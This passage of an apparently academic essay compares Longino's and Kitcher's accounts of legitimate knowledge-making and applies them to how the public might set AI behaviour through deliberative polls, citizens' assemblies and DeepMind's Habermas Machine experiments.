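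A developer could satisfy Longino's norms and still reach a different verdict from Kitcher's, because Longino requires people to answer one another's arguments and Kitcher also requires them to give weight to one another's wishes. Suppose the developer favours Own view, runs a public forum about the policy for a year, publishes its evidence and answers every serious objection. The disability campaigner shows that the assistant's opinions upset people who already feel like a burden. The developer accepts her evidence, stops claiming that the policy is harmless and has the assistant give more space to the opposing view. But it keeps Own view, because its published aim is frankness and nobody has shown that this aim conflicts with its other commitments. The developer has followed all four norms, yet none of the five representatives ranked Own view first after mutual engagement.

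A developer could also reach Kitcher's verdict without any open criticism. Suppose a manager chooses Ask first because it seems least likely to embarrass the company, consults nobody and publishes no reasons. If the Borda count gives the ideal verdict, this choice matches it. Kitcher's later demand for ideal transparency would count against the secrecy, but not against the policy. The lack of criticism would become a problem when the facts changed. The man with motor neurone disease, for instance, stopped preferring Own view because the model's opinions were unstable. If a new model gave stable opinions, nobody at the company would know that an important reason against Own view had disappeared.

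More communication does not always lead to better conclusions, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the social dimensions of knowledge describes Kevin Zollman's mathematical models of scientific communities. In these models, a group in which each researcher heard from only two others was more likely to agree on the correct hypothesis than one in which everyone heard from everyone, though it took longer. Zollman suggests that dense communication led doctors to abandon too soon the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Later researchers found that the effect disappears in larger groups, or when one hypothesis is much more likely than the other. Longino's norms concern how people treat criticism more than how many people hear it, so Zollman's results do not refute her. But they give a developer some reason to let groups of critics work independently before bringing them together.

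### Whether the norms rest on political liberalism

Longino defends her norms mainly as ways to get better knowledge. Sample (2023), in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*, argues that they ultimately rest on political liberalism, a commitment to free debate among equals. Longino calls her norms features of an "idealized epistemic community", and Sample asks who idealised it. Longino also says the norms make criticism effective, but Sample thinks Longino defines effective criticism in terms of the kind of community she already favours.

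Sample draws on Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's history of the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle. Boyle wanted to settle questions about nature through public experiments, so people who rejected experiments could not speak with authority. Any rules for establishing knowledge will exclude somebody. If an AI developer considered only objections backed by data, for example, it would exclude people who object on religious grounds, even if anyone could post in its forum.

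Other critics disagree about what follows from the norms' political basis. According to Sample, Kristen Intemann objects that a community open to every value gives racist and sexist values the same standing as feminist ones. Anna Leuschner argues that Longino's account risks being circular unless a democratically accountable process helps decide how to structure the community. Sample does not reject liberal values, but thinks philosophers should state and defend them openly.

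Longino can give a reason for diversity that does not depend on liberalism. She told De Toffoli that diversity has a political justification, because a democratic society needs a full range of perspectives. She also gave an intellectual justification, taken from John Stuart Mill, that people make mistakes and need others to correct them. This second justification applies even to an authoritarian government, which should want critics to check the design of its nuclear reactors.

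This defence works much less well for setting values. The government would want its critics to find a faulty valve, but it may see no mistake in a chatbot that favours the official religion. It could also invite criticism from engineers without treating ordinary citizens as their equals. Someone who wants every affected person to have a say in an AI system's values will therefore need a political argument as well as Mill's. Longino's norms share this limitation with Gabriel's fair process.

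Religious participants fare better under contextual empiricism than under ideal endorsement, because the imam starts with equal standing without having to set religious beliefs aside, and keeps it by responding to criticism. However, the community's public standards determine which responses are relevant, so the imam would also need a chance to challenge those standards.

### Eigi's case for building on Longino

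Jaana Eigi, a philosopher at the University of Tartu, argues for building on Longino instead of Kitcher. *Two Millian Arguments* (Eigi 2012) begins with Kitcher's view that researchers should sometimes refrain from studying supposed innate differences between races or sexes. He was concerned about societies where old prejudices survive, because a finding that seems to support a prejudice revives it there, while a finding against it does little to weaken it. People also tend to overestimate the evidence for inequality. Kitcher thought this research could make it harder for members of disadvantaged groups to live as they chose, but that banning it would backfire because the public would see the ban as political censorship.

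Eigi reports an objection from Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin that if conscientious researchers leave the field, those who remain are more likely to be prejudiced. She proposes judging the research by Longino's norms. Kitcher himself had complained that some researchers kept the same assumptions despite strong criticism. If so, they fail the norm of uptake, and other people can refuse to accept their conclusions as knowledge without anyone having to ban the research.

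In *The Social Organisation of Science as a Question for Philosophy of Science*, Eigi (2016) extends the argument to well-ordered science as a whole. She criticises Kitcher's treatment of experts, local knowledge and public participation, and develops an alternative from Longino's ideas. In the case about assisted dying, a hospice nurse has local knowledge of how patients read a list of arguments when they are frightened. Experts might tutor her in Kitcher's procedure, but Longino's norms would let her correct them.

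Eigi's solution is attractive because it protects free inquiry and lets outsiders challenge bad research without waiting for an official decision. But Kitcher's original worry was that the public would give the research too much credit, and people who overrate it may never hear that it failed Longino's norms. The solution is weaker still for AI. Critics could refuse to believe a company's claim that its chatbot is safe for people in despair, but the chatbot would go on talking to those people. The critics would also need some power over the company.

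### Using both standards

Kitcher's review suggests a way to assign different problems to the two standards. He complained that Longino had not distinguished what he called the Millian problem from the Interest problem. The Millian problem arises when a community overlooks a correct hypothesis because the people likely to think of it are absent. Before the 1970s, for instance, primatologists studying dominance concentrated on aggression between males. Women who entered the field found that apparently subordinate males could reproduce successfully by befriending females. The Interest problem arises when accurate research serves only some people's concerns, as in the neglect of malaria. Kitcher wanted to address the Millian problem by broadening the range of researchers, and the Interest problem by changing the institutions that allocate money.

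Longino's norms would help with a Millian problem, such as an AI developer never learning about the suicide forums, because they let in people who know about them. They would help less with an Interest problem, such as a developer knowing about the forums but writing its rules to please paying customers. Open criticism could expose this but would not oblige the developer to care about everyone affected, which Kitcher requires of his deliberators.

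A community could combine the standards by making mutual engagement one of the public standards that critics may invoke. The campaigner could then object that Own view gave no weight to the wishes of people who feel like a burden, and the developer would have to answer her. Longino's account allows this, because a community can adopt ethical guidelines and revise them later. Combining the standards would also let real people say when a company had guessed their wishes wrongly. Participants who thought mutual engagement demanded too much could argue for a different guideline.

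This would not make the process and the outcome fully independent, because the participants help decide which outcomes count as good. The standards could still conflict. Suppose a developer keeps Own view after a year of open criticism, and a critic says that ideal deliberators would have rejected it. Nobody can observe those deliberators, so the critic's best evidence would be what another group of real people concluded after learning about the issue and listening to each other. The developer would then have to judge which of the two imperfect discussions was better informed and which left out fewer of the people affected.

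## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls on AI

Ordinary people in several countries have already attended organised briefings and discussions about how AI should behave. These events are the closest anyone has come to observing the deliberators Kitcher imagined. Many were deliberative polls, a method James Fishkin developed. His Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University ran several of these polls, usually with a technology company as a partner.

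### How a deliberative poll works

1. A polling firm asks a sample of the population to rate a list of specific proposals.
2. The organisers invite some of these people to deliberate and put others in a control group, which only answers surveys.
3. The participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal.
4. They discuss the proposals in small moderated groups, and each group agrees on questions for the experts.
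5. Experts with competing views answer the questions in front of all the participants.
6. The participants and the control group rate the proposals again.

The organisers then estimate the effect of deliberation as

(participants' rating after − before) − (control group's rating after − before).

If the participants' average support for a proposal rose from 5 to 6.5, and the control group's from 5 to 5.5, the estimated effect of deliberation would be one point. Subtracting the control group's increase removes changes that would have happened anyway, for instance because chatbots were in the news that week.

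An ordinary poll stops after the first step. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reported that 64% of US adults held that view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 that worded the question differently. Depending on the wording, between 55% and 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

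Such polls are a much weaker guide to what people would give up for a slower pace. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a more demanding question, on which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This question at least mentions slower development, but respondents still have to guess how long the delay would be and what it would hold up. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) similarly argues that polls on regulation give only broad indications of how the public might judge particular proposals.

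### Kitcher's version

Kitcher suggested in 2011 that a modified form of deliberative polling could bring real societies closer to his ideal. Irzık and Kurtulmus describe his version as having three stages. Experts first explain the scientific consensus on an issue and the methods behind it. The citizens then hear challenges to the consensus, and finally the scientists answer those challenges. The citizens keep pressing until they have resolved their doubts, and only then report a unanimous verdict.

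Fishkin's method records whatever opinions people end up with, whereas Kitcher's gives the scientists the last word and ends when everyone agrees with them. Kitcher's method may suit a question such as whether a vaccine causes autism, but it does not suit choosing an AI's values, because engineers have no consensus to defend on whether a chatbot should share its opinion of assisted dying. Fishkin's original version is the better model for AI.

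Irzık and Kurtulmus have two worries about the tutors that apply to either version. First, Kitcher wanted to rebuild public trust in experts, but his procedure works only if the citizens already trust the experts who teach them. Irzık and Kurtulmus recommend choosing tutors without conflicts of interest and telling the citizens about the tutors' credentials. Second, they think one-way tutoring "smacks of indoctrination". They say the experts should answer valid criticism and the citizens should sometimes teach the experts.

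They also explain why people who did not take part might care about the result. Most of the public will never master the evidence on a complicated subject. But if a group of citizens accepts a conclusion after studying it, others can reasonably suppose they would have accepted it too. The less the participants resemble everyone else, the weaker this inference is.

### Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots

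In October 2023, Meta held a deliberative poll on the principles that should guide AI chatbots. Many of its questions were ones a model specification might address, such as whether a chatbot may give offensive answers or take part in a romantic relationship. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

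The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels, and about a third were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of those people and assigned another 1,502 to the control group. In the end 1,545 people deliberated over one weekend, and 1,108 in the control group completed both surveys.

Meta chose the countries and worked on the design with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. An advisory committee supplied many of the experts and vetted the briefing materials, which set out arguments for and against 38 proposals. The participants met by video on a Stanford platform that managed the speaking queue, prompted people who had stayed silent and intervened when anyone was uncivil.

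The table gives the estimated effect of deliberation on support for four proposals, on a scale from 0 to 10. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
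| Use data such as online activity to personalise replies | −0.16 | −0.11 | +0.24 | −0.04 |
| Let informed users use chatbots as they like, including for romance | −0.35 | +0.60* | −0.08 | +0.11 |

The first two rows are the most persuasive evidence that deliberation changed people's minds in a sensible way. Participants in all four countries became more favourable to a chatbot that remembers conversations openly and less favourable to one that does so secretly. A developer could learn from this that informed people object mainly to the secrecy, which a simple question about "memory" might not have revealed.

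The forum produced statistically significant changes in opinion in 30 of 144 cases (36 proposals in each of four countries), and most of these changes were smaller than one point. At the usual 5% threshold, about seven would appear by chance even if deliberation had no effect. Stanford's researchers add that unchanged opinions are also worth knowing, because participants kept them after hearing the arguments against them.

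The German results need more caution. Before deliberation, the German participants differed significantly from the control group on 13 of the 36 proposals. Five of Germany's eight significant effects were on those proposals, and all five were in the direction that would close the initial gap. This would happen if some of the first answers were unusually high or low by chance and later answers returned towards normal. The Brazilian result on secret memory does not have this problem, because Brazilian participants began less favourable than the control group and moved further away from it.

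Large differences between countries remained after deliberation. Before the event, Brazilian participants rated personalisation based on data such as online activity at 7.0 on average, and German participants rated it at 4.0. Neither average changed measurably. Participants in the four countries deliberated separately, in their own languages, so German participants never had to explain any worries about privacy to Brazilian participants.

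The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose after deliberation, from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. These are before-and-after figures, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons with the control group. They also suit the sponsor's interests, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the exercise.

In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) said that Meta would publish the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them, and that it would hold a similar forum in more countries. Meta kept both promises, but neither required it to change a chatbot. It told Democracy Technologies that its commitment was "very real" but that it was still working out how to bring input from such forums into its system.

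### Later forums, and an assembly that led to a law

Stanford's lab has since held at least four more deliberative polls on AI, three of them with Meta:

| Date | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | How AI agents should personalise their help and interact with users |
| October 2025 | 202 people across the US and 52 in Colorado | Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers |
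| November 2025 | 319 people in the US | Sharing data with wearable AI devices |
| November 2025 | 503 people in India and the US | How people should use AI agents, and where they see the most value |

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for its user, such as booking a flight. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* presents the 2024 event, on AI agents, as an expansion of the one on chatbots. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers the only one of the four events that concerned legislation. Both that event and the forum on wearables (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) compared participants with control groups. The Colorado sample had only 52 people, and even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

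The forum on agents involved several companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* names Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, with advice from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds DoorDash and Microsoft. Several firms are less likely than one to slant a briefing towards a particular product, but all of these firms would benefit if people used more agents. The guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them, which are reasonable questions but also ones a marketing department would ask.

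Taiwan's government went further in 2024, when fraudsters were using AI-generated videos of famous people to advertise scams. The government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what it should do, according to *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, the site of Audrey Tang, who was digital minister at the time. Thousands of people volunteered, and a lottery picked 447 who matched the country's demographics. They met in 44 online rooms and proposed three measures: labelling unsigned advertisements as probable scams, making platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes, and slowing down services that did not comply. 85% of the participants agreed, and the legislature passed a law with support from several parties.

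This is Tang's account of Tang's own project, and the 85% is a final figure, so it doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. The subject was also easier than that of Meta's forum, since very few people support scams. But the design had two strengths that Meta's forum lacked. It began by asking the public for ideas instead of giving them a finished list, and an elected legislature acted on the answer.

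Other organisers have convened smaller panels in person. Belgium's government brought together 60 people chosen by lot over three weekends in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. In Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data ran an 11-member People's Panel on AI around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Panels like these normally end with recommendations instead of a second survey, so it is hard to separate what members learned from what they already thought. They do allow longer conversations, and a group of 11 can come to understand one another's worries well, but it is too small to be representative of a country.

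### How close the forums come to Kitcher's ideal

Kitcher's deliberation needs representatives of everyone affected who have learned the facts and care about one another's wishes. The evidence that a forum met these conditions is best for Meta's 2023 forum, but it is much better for representation and learning than for concern about one another's wishes.

The organisers measured representation by age, gender and education, and weighted the results to match each country. They also checked that the participants' initial opinions resembled the control group's. But everyone in the control group had also expressed interest in the event, so this check could not detect a difference between people who want to spend a weekend discussing AI and people who don't. About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar less than a year after its launch, which suggests that they were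 unusually interested in AI. An ordinary poll is less prone to this problem because it takes only a few minutes.

A random sample can also miss the people with most at stake. Motor neurone disease affects fewer than one person in 10,000, so a panel of 400 would very probably include nobody with it. Kitcher's ideal includes a representative of that perspective, however rare. Organisers could reserve places for people whom a rule would affect severely, or have them speak as experts, but somebody would then have to decide which groups qualified.

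Stanford measured knowledge as well as opinion. Agreement with the true statement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data, one sign of learning, rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States but by less than 4 in Brazil and Germany. Kitcher also requires participants to know how a rule would affect people unlike themselves, and a test of facts about chatbots would not show whether they do.

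Mutual engagement was mostly assumed rather than tested. Chang and colleagues found that people who had used chatbots and people who had not generally moved closer together. This could mean that each side gave weight to the other's wishes, but it could equally mean that both learned the same facts. In Brazil the two groups moved apart on whether chatbots should be allowed to give offensive answers to users who had been warned, because the non-users withdrew their support. In Taiwan, as Tang recounts, participants had to convince the nine other people at their table before an idea could go forward. That rule makes people listen, but a persuasive participant could satisfy it without caring about the others. A more direct test would be to ask participants, before and after deliberation, which policy they would want for themselves and which they would accept for the sake of someone they had met,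 and compare the answers.

### A global assembly and the Citizens' Track

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) explain why this agreement did not stop the race. They compare the companies to hunters in a story from Rousseau. Together the hunters can catch a stag, which would feed them all for days. But each can also chase a hare, a small but certain meal, and if even one does, the stag escapes.

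Suppose a share of the stag is worth 5 and a hare is worth 2. A hunter with four companions should stay only if the chance that all four stay is above 40%. If each is 90% reliable, that chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and staying is worth 3.3 on average. If each is 70% reliable, the chance is only 24%, and the hunter should take the hare, even though everyone wants the same things as before and only their confidence in each other has changed.

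Landemore and Tang conclude that AI companies and governments need assurance more than they need a world authority to coerce them. Assurance requires a way to verify that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness whom all parties believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access to their systems, which would help with verification. But if the labs engage the evaluators and define the risks, the evaluations will not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and national governments.

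The argument depends on everyone preferring the stag. President Trump, whom Hendrix quotes, has rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believed this would race even if it were certain the others would stop, so a trustworthy witness would not change its mind. Landemore and Tang think such a government is mistaken, because a temporary lead might ruin the leader too. An assembly could help persuade it, but persuasion is slower and less certain than reassurance. The assembly's members would also depend on evaluators for the facts, since 1,000 people chosen by lot cannot inspect a data centre. They could decide how much risk is acceptable, much as Kitcher's participants weigh projects whose chances experts have estimated.

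A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had set out a plan that relied on AI companies to start the process. She argues that a worldwide series of assemblies would be best but might take too long. She would begin with a consultation through chatbots that already reach about a billion people each, which could produce draft principles within months. People around the world would then discuss and correct the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. Local and national assemblies would follow, ideally with referendums, and a global assembly would approve, amend or replace the result. She suggests that the United Nations convene the global assembly, so that the companies do not end up owning the process.

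The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make local assemblies and global citizen deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, and Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper, held events in Geneva and published recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on AI governance. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

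Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) already included a global assembly among five options, along with regional panels that would feed public views into scientific reports and summits. Local assemblies are easier to start and can hear from people whom a global lottery would miss, but their results are harder to combine because each community may answer a different question.

### Cost, mandate and capture

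Deliberation takes a lot of people's time. YouGov had to interview more than ten people for every one who took part in Meta's forum, and the participants together spent about 3,000 days on it. A developer could do this only for a handful of important questions, though moderation software has made large events cheaper. Not every decision has to wait for an assembly. *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* suggests that assemblies could set limits in advance, let officials act quickly within them in an emergency, and later review whether the officials had acted legitimately.

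The objection about mandate is harder to answer. Nobody elected the participants, but Austin points out that nobody elected Altman either. That is a fair defence of an assembly that replaces a company's private judgment, but not of one that overrules a parliament. Taiwan avoided the difficulty by leaving the final decision to its legislature. Landemore wants her global principles to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners invoke. She would also attach penalties to refusing them, such as exclusion from joint safety research.

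An assembly can also have too little power. Richardson objects to Kitcher's citizen juries on the grounds that people cannot deliberate properly about their society's aims unless their representatives can decide important matters. Meta's participants rated the event at 8 out of 10 or higher, so they evidently found it worthwhile without any such power, but they might not feel the same after several forums with no visible effect. A developer could partly answer Richardson's objection by promising in advance to either adopt any proposal that wins, say, two-thirds support or publish its reasons for refusing.

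A company that sponsors a forum can capture it long before anyone votes, by choosing the countries and helping to choose the subject. The 36 proposals that Chang and colleagues compared with the control group all concerned how chatbots should behave, not who should make the rules. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* calls deliberation inside AI labs "promising, but constrained", and notes that a few private firms hold most of the expertise that oversight requires. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, labs have also funded research on AI and democracy inspired by work on random selection and deliberation. The institute would like a broader agenda that includes whether AI will make democracies more or less stable.

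Independent funding would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. Organisers could also publish the whole briefing and have opponents of the sponsoring company write half of it. They would learn more by giving one group a briefing written by the company and another group one written by its critics, then comparing the groups' conclusions. If the groups agreed, outsiders would have good reason to think that the result had not depended on who wrote the briefing.

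Campaigners can try to capture an assembly too. *World Citizen Assembly about AI Announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advised readers who joined a planned assembly to coordinate with experts to flag errors and misconceptions "on the pro-safety side". Random selection makes it hard to plant people, but organisers usually select from volunteers. If 1% of a population campaigned about AI and all of them volunteered, but only 2% of everyone else did, campaigners would make up about a third of the volunteers. Balancing the panel by age and region would not remove them. Organisers would need to ask everyone they contacted, including those who declined, for their views on AI, and then choose a panel whose views matched those of the whole group.

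## Controlled experiments with AI mediators and AI persuaders

Even an assembly with fairly chosen members needs someone to turn their opinions into a shared text, and whoever drafts it can favour one side. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried giving this job to a language model, which drafts, summarises or revises statements meant to win a group's agreement. This is called AI-mediated deliberation. Researchers can run it with hundreds of small groups and change one feature at a time, which they cannot do with a single large assembly. Other researchers have measured how well AI systems persuade people, which matters here because Kitcher's participants need tutors, and a chatbot would cost much less than a panel of experts.

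### How the Habermas Machine works

DeepMind's researchers named their system the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report trials with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question:

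1. Each person privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. One language model drafts many candidate statements on behalf of the whole group.
3. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with a social choice rule and shows the group the statements that do best.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
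6. Each person privately criticises the winner, the system drafts revised statements, and the group ranks those.

A later assessment by an overlapping team, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), identifies the social choice rule as the Schulze method. This method compares every pair of statements and looks for one that beats all the others.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal, who disagreed about the midnight gambling deposit, each write a paragraph. The first model drafts three statements. Under Refuse, the assistant holds the deposit until morning. Under Remind, it mentions the user's earlier request and then does what the user decides. Under Obey, it places the deposit without comment. The second model predicts how much each person would agree with each statement, out of 10:

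| | Refuse | Remind | Obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Cal | 1 | 6 | 8 |

The system keeps only the order of each person's scores, so Ana cannot gain influence by sounding angrier. Ben and Cal prefer Remind to Refuse, and Ana and Ben prefer Remind to Obey. Remind therefore beats each alternative by two votes to one, although only Ben ranks it first.

A bad prediction can change the winner. If Ben writes one hurried line and the model wrongly infers that he prefers Obey to Remind, Obey wins both its contests instead. The participants can correct the mistake when they vote themselves, but only if Remind is among the statements they see.

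Larger groups may have no statement that beats all the others. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by 6 to 3, B to C by 7 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 4. With three statements, the Schulze method in effect ignores the narrowest majority, so A wins. The method also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when a model can produce ten versions of Remind in a few seconds.

### What the 2024 trials found

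To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. The groups preferred the system's statements 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result does not show that the system would beat a professional. The system's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but there was no measurable difference in the panel's ratings of how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions.

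In the main trials, 1,692 participants in 349 groups preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. People might like a revision simply because they put more effort into it, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which some revisions ignored the criticisms that participants had written. These groups ranked the revisions that used the criticisms above those that didn't, which is good evidence that the criticism itself improved the text.

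The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Another 372 people read one another's opinions without any group statement, and their groups became no less divided. Groups seemed to converge similarly when a human mediator's statement had won, so a good joint statement may have this effect whether a human or an AI writes it.

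Agreement could come at the expense of the minority. To test this, the researchers used a program that turns text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. Even so, participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

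Tessler and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 200 people recruited to match the UK population by the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises citizens' assemblies. Every group discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions in 2023, and the groups again became less divided. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. If deliberation tends towards an answer, Kitcher would hope to see separate groups move the same way. But the analysis was exploratory and found some evidence of a common shift on only five questions. All the groups also used the same mediator, though the researchers found no sign that a slant in its statements explained the shifts.

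### The designers' reassessment and Fishkin's trilemma

Fishkin argues that democracies struggle to combine political equality, mass participation and careful deliberation. A referendum gives millions of people an equal vote but little reason to study the question. An online forum can be open and thoughtful, but organised groups may dominate it. A deliberative poll treats its participants equally and gets them to deliberate, but only a few hundred people can take part. In a 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues ask whether AI could ease this problem, known as Fishkin's trilemma.

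The researchers are most hopeful that AI mediators could let more people participate. No human mediator could combine 1,000 paragraphs into one statement, but the amount of text that leading language models can read at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. The researchers also worry that a statement written to win the approval of 1,000 people may be short and bland, and that nobody could easily check whether the AI had invented some of the opinions in it.

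They suggest that the mediator work in stages, finding common ground first at 100 tables of ten people, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statement at every stage. But the seating plan might then determine how much of a minority's view survives. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people share an objection. If one of them sits at each table, the objection may get only half a sentence in every table's statement, which the next stage could easily drop. If they sit together, they fill ten tables and control an entire cluster.

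People's patience also limits how many can take part, because they still have to read, write and return for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI delegates that would deliberate for them.

A mediator that counts every predicted ranking equally would still be unfair if it usually predicted some people's rankings wrongly. Language models may be less accurate at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, and too few of the people whose answers were used to train the Habermas Machine were over 65. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them.

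The 2024 trials provide the least evidence about the quality of deliberation, because their designers deliberately left out the quality of information. There is some evidence from other research that automation need not make a discussion worse. In a 2023 study of Stanford's online platform, cited by Tessler and colleagues, participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. That moderator managed the conversation but did not write joint statements.

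### Which of Kitcher's conditions the trials test

The representative sample partly meets Kitcher's requirement that every affected perspective have a representative, at least within one country. The trials hardly test his other requirements.

Participants had no tutors, and the UK assembly skipped the stages in which citizens normally gather facts and question experts. Tessler and colleagues warn that if people's opinions are ill-informed, the statement may be too. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the system as looking for common ground "among already informed participants". In the invented case about assisted dying, the nurse and the campaigner using a Habermas Machine would have learned about the suicide forums only if another participant had mentioned them, and the machine might have drafted an excellent statement in favour of refusing.

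The trials provide slightly better evidence of mutual engagement. Participants preferred the revised statements, which gave the minority more than its proportional weight. People in the majority cast most of the votes, so many of them probably preferred a text that conceded something to the other side. But they may just have thought it was better argued. They never met the people they disagreed with and gave up nothing by agreeing, so they could approve a balanced paragraph about assisted dying without caring about those people.

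A statement that wins approval may also be too vague to serve as a rule. Ana, Ben and Cal could all endorse "the assistant should respect both past resolutions and present freedom", but an engineer could not train a model on it. Developers could reduce this problem by having the system draft only descriptions of behaviour that are precise enough to test. The groups would probably agree less often, but their agreements would be more useful.

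### Objections to machine-made consensus

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but has doubts about a system that generates consensus, specifically about the nature of the agreement, whether the process is morally inclusive, and the idea of rationality implicit in the design. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reads Volpe as arguing that deliberation requires a kind of autonomy that people lose when they cannot contest how others represent their views.

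Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the Habermas Machine gives humans a secondary role. As Zaghouani reads it, the paper also argues that choosing what to optimise, which data to train on and how to combine votes builds in a particular view of what deliberation should achieve. Habermas also criticised the project, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a blog post about a German newspaper report. He reportedly said in April 2025 that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion.

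The designers have answered this kind of objection without naming Volpe or Palomo Hernández. In 2024 they wrote that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. In a 2026 paper they added that common ground can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would prepare people for a vote or a negotiation. They describe the system's statements as proposals that people can criticise and reject, and say the system should not produce binding policies on its own.

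This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the technology must hide disagreement. It is a less convincing defence of the system tested, because the researchers trained it to maximise approval, and a frank list of disagreements may win less approval than a graceful compromise. The evidence is mixed on whether participants could contest how the system represented them. They could criticise the statement, and their criticism changed it. But the criticism went to a machine, which revised the text without explaining why it accepted some points and ignored others. Longino's norm of uptake would require someone to answer the participants, and her norm of shared standards would require the designers to let others challenge their definition of a good statement.

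Zaghouani proposes a system that would help with both problems. It would link each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it, and test each link by removing the contribution and redrafting the clause. If the clause stayed the same, the contribution probably had not mattered. Participants could flag clauses that misrepresented them, and each statement would have to include a line listing unresolved conflicts. The proposal includes an evaluation plan but no results from real groups.

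### Choosing a principle without knowing who benefits

Other DeepMind researchers had already run an experiment in which fairness appeared to cost people money. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) adapted Rawls's thought experiment to the choice of a principle for an AI assistant, in five studies with 2,508 people.

Each participant joined a game in which four players harvested trees, apparently for a cash bonus. Some players had fields full of trees and others had very few. The participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest, which was either to help the players who were worst off or to collect as many trees as possible by working in the richest fields. Half the participants knew which field they had when they chose, while the others chose behind a veil of ignorance and learned their field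 afterwards. The other three players were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants believed they were human.

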